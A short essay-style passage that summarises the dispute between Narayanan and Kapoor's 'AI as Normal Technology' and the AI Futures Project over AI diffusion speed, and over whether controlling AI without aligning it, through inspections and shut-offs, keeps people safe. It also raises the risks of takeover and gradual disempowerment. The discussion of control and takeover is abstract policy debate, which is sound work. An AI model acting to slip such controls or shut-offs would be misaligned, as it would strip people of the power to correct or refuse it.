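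In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, disputes most of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises. It denies that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed, that strict speed limits hold back AI progress, and that people could stay safe by controlling AI without aligning it. If the project is right about control, inspections and shut-offs would be much less useful than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but if they are right that AI would spread slowly, people would have decades to correct mistakes.

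Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to policymakers would carry a risk even if AI takeover were impossible. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up that advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Someone who fears gradual disempowerment has reason to support resilience but worry about diffusion, because spreading AI through companies and governments is how people would lose their influence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep a role by specifying and overseeing what AI does. Whether governments should encourage diffusion therefore depends on whether that work would give people real power to refuse.
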